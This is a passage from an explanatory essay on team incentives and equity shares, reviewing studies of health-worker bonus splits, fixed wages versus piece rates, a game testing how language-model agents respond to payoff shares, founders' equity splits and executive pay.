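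Sharing may instead have done better because people respond strongly to the first 1,000 leones and barely to the next 1,000. Two half-bonuses would then beat a whole one even if the two jobs had nothing to do with each other. Supervisors increased their effort as much for half the bonus as for all of it, which fits this explanation as well as it fits complementarity. A group in which one person got 1,000 leones and the other nothing would have separated the two explanations, but the experiment had no such group. Deserranno and colleagues instead looked for a flattening response among people who should be more prone to it, and found no sign of one. Their better evidence is that supervisors also put in substantial effort when only the workers earned a bonus. A flattening response to one's own pay can't explain that, but complementarity can, because supervisors have a reason to give advice if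 it is more useful to health workers who work hard. Sharing also helped more where the workers had less experience and so needed more advice.

To estimate the best division of the bonus, Deserranno and colleagues fitted a model of the programme to these results. In the model, the supervisor's effort raises the return to the worker's effort by up to 146%, and visits are highest when the worker gets 56% of the bonus and the supervisor 44%. Without this complementarity, the model fitted much worse and wrongly predicted that giving the worker the whole bonus would produce the most visits.

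Under the estimated best split, a supervisor with eight health workers in separate villages gets 44% of all the bonus money. This is close to what equity centrality implies for someone in much the same position, whose colleagues all work with him but not with one another, which is half of the equity. The match is only suggestive, because the bonus depended on each worker's own visits, not on the unit's total, and the estimate maximises visits while the owner in the theory maximises profit.

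### Between no share and a full one

The workshop model predicts that workers on a fixed wage make no effort, which nobody takes literally. To measure how much a fixed wage reduces output, researchers have to account for people choosing jobs partly by how they pay. Workers on a fixed wage may produce less because it gives them no reason to hurry, or because slow workers prefer fixed wages, a problem economists call adverse selection.

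Herbst (2026), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, separated the two with 3,030 people who do small jobs online. They had five minutes to type as many sentences as they could, and all got a dollar for taking part. A control group of 302 also earned three cents for each correct sentence. The others could choose between that piece rate and a fixed payment, which Herbst set at random between $1.20 and $21 an hour. After they chose, but before they began, he unexpectedly raised the payment to $21 for some who had accepted a low wage.

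Because the offers were random, people with generous offers were on average like people with poor ones, except that they were more likely to take the fixed wage. Any difference in output between the two groups as a whole therefore reflects the form of pay. Herbst estimates that working for a fixed wage reduced output by $0.61 an hour, or 8.7% of the average, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 15%.

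The surprise raises show that higher offers attracted more productive workers. Among people who ended up with the same $21 an hour, those who had accepted offers of $3 or less produced $4.62 worth of sentences an hour, while those who had accepted $10.80 or more produced $6.56. The raises themselves had no noticeable effect on output, which agrees with the model, in which a higher fixed wage doesn't increase effort.

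The 8.7% loss comes from a complete change of incentive. Herbst set the piece rate near the market price of the work, so workers on it kept roughly everything they produced, making b about one. If effort rises in proportion to b, an equal partner in a firm of five would produce about 1.7% more than under a fixed wage, and someone with 1% of a firm would produce less than 0.1% more. The experiment may understate the effect of incentives in a real job, because a five-minute typing task leaves little time to slack. Clients on the platform can also refuse to pay for careless work, so even the fixed wage came with some supervision.

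Herbst also finds a cost to performance pay. He estimates that 55% of the workers would accept lower expected earnings in exchange for a fixed wage, but that only 49% would get one in a competitive market, because fixed wages attract slower workers, which leads employers to lower their offers. The resulting loss is about five cents per hour of work.

Herbst compares no share with a full one, but the theory also predicts the share at which effort should start. Malenfant (2026) tested this in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* by varying the share in small steps, with AI language models in place of workers. In his game, an agent can answer its own question for a sure 0.35, or look up a safety fact that another agent needs, at a cost k. Looking it up makes the team succeed, which is worth 1, and the agent receives a share α of that. The agent therefore gains from looking it up only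 if α is above 0.35 + k, which is the cut-off share in the earlier theoretical models when effort adds 1 to output. At nine values of k, Malenfant measured the share at which each language model began to look up the fact more than half of the time. The average distance from the predicted share was 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 looked it up more than half of the time at every share. When looking it up lowered the agent's own payoff, Fable 5 still did so in 98% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 46%, although both answered questions about the payoffs correctly. The instructions state every payoff and the partner's behaviour is scripted, so the game tests whether an agent that knows its incentive acts on it. In a real team, a worker would first have to guess the payoffs and how the partner will behave.

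### Founders who choose their own split

Start-up founders often divide the equity themselves, and many divide it equally. Kagan, Lovejoy and Leider, in *Designing Incentives in Startup Teams*, cite a survey by Hellmann and Wasserman in which 35% of North American technology start-ups did so. In that survey, start-ups with equal splits had less outside investment. Advice to founders usually warns against equal splits because they reward a lazy partner as much as a hard-working one. But family firms also tend to choose equal splits and seldom look for outside investors, so the survey doesn't show that equal splits reduce investment.

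Kagan and colleagues therefore had students play a game in pairs. In each of two stages, each player divided ten units of effort between the venture and a safe alternative, which paid five points a unit. Chance halved each player's contribution to the venture, left it unchanged or doubled it. The venture's final value was the total contribution from the first stage multiplied by the total from the second. If both players put in everything, the venture was worth about 506 points on average, so an equal split gave each of them about 253, compared with 100 for putting everything into the safe alternative.

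The pairs could agree on an equal split, a split in proportion to contributions, or one of two forms of vesting, in which a player who contributed too little in a stage lost ten percentage points of equity to the other player. Pairs that chose equal splits put in far less effort than pairs that chose proportional ones, a gap of 43 percentage points of the effort available. When the experimenters imposed the contracts, the gap was about 9 points, and there was almost no gap in the first round.

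Most of the difference therefore came from who chose each contract, since low contributors tended to choose equal splits and high contributors avoided them. *Equity Contracts and Incentive Design in Start-Up Teams*, the published version, draws the same conclusion and advises investors to pay at least as much attention to founders' personalities as to their contracts. Kagan and colleagues also let some pairs wait until after the first stage to agree on a contract. By then each player had seen what the other contributed, so free riders found it harder to get an equal split, and the gap in effort between the contracts shrank.

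The game is a weaker test of incentives than it appears from these numbers. With these payoffs, a player who cares only about his own earnings should invest everything under all four contracts, so the theory predicts no gap when the contract is imposed. We can't learn from the experiment what an equal split does when it makes slacking profitable, as it would with ten founders instead of two. The players were also students who earned about $14 for an hour, not people who had left their jobs.

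Players put in more effort in the second stage if their partner had contributed a lot in the first. They didn't do so if their own contribution had been high by luck, although this made further effort more profitable in the same way. They seem to have been repaying their partner's effort, which the sharing rule doesn't explain.

### What managers' pay implies

Researchers cannot randomly assign executive pay. In *Are Top Management Teams Compensated as Teams?*, Li instead assumes that shareholders design pay to prevent shirking, and uses observed pay to infer what they believe about their managers. Li compares a model in which shareholders worry that a single manager will shirk while the others work with one in which the managers choose their efforts together. The second model fits the pay data better.

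The estimates imply that a firm would lose between 4% and 15% of its value if its managers shirked, and that the risk premium accounts for a large part of the differences in pay within and between firms. Li also calculates that shareholders who now set each manager's pay separately could cut total pay by up to $17 million by treating the managers as a team. One likely reason is that shirking by a whole team is much easier to detect in the results than shirking by one manager, so shareholders can deter it with less risk in each manager's pay.

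These figures are much larger than anything in the bakeries, which makes sense because managers' decisions affect a whole company. But nobody observed the managers shirking. The 4% to 15% is the loss that would justify their contracts. If boards overpay executives for other reasons, such as friendship or imitation, the model wrongly counts some of the excess as pay needed to motivate effort.

### From team bonuses to equity

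Most of these payments differ from an equity share in several ways at once.

| Study | What pay depended on | Form of the payment | People sharing it | Relation to other pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friebel and colleagues | Shop's sales | Bonus above a target, up to a cap | About 5 | Added to wages |
| Knez and Simester | Airline's punctuality | Fixed sum for reaching a target | 35,000 | Added to wages |
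| Hamilton and colleagues | Group's output | Rate per piece | One group | Replaced individual piece rates |
| Deserranno and colleagues | One worker's visits | Fixed sum per visit | 2 | Added to salaries |
| Herbst | Own output | Rate per sentence | 1 | Alternative to a fixed wage |
| Kagan and colleagues | Value of the venture | Share, fixed or adjusted for contributions | 2 | No wage |

The field experiments in bakeries and villages, and the scheme at Continental, added group pay to an unchanged wage. They show the effect of an extra incentive, but not the effect of replacing part of the wage with a share. A worker who gives up salary for shares bears a risk that a bakery assistant with an occasional bonus doesn't. Total pay also rose in these cases, so gratitude for the extra money could explain some of the extra output, although Herbst's surprise raises suggest it wouldn't explain much.

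The size of the group matters even more. In the bakeries, the bonus paid about 26 cents per extra dollar of sales, or roughly five cents to each of the five or so eligible people in a shop. If the chain had instead divided a tenth of the company equally among its 1,300 employees, an assistant who added a dollar to the company's value would have gained less than a hundredth of a cent. The shop bonus was therefore more than six hundred times as strong. It was also paid within weeks and depended on sales, which the assistants could see from behind the counter.

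Unlike these bonuses, equity rewards anything that raises the company's value. Continental's $65 bonus was the same for first place as for fifth, and it gave nobody a reason to be kinder to passengers or more careful with the engines. Studies lasting a few months or years are unlikely to pick up the value of work like that. Of the people studied here, Li's managers are the most likely to hold enough real stock for it to matter, but they have no comparison group. To test equity itself, a company would have to give shares to a random half of its small teams, reduce those teams' wages to match, and wait long enough for the shares to be worth something.
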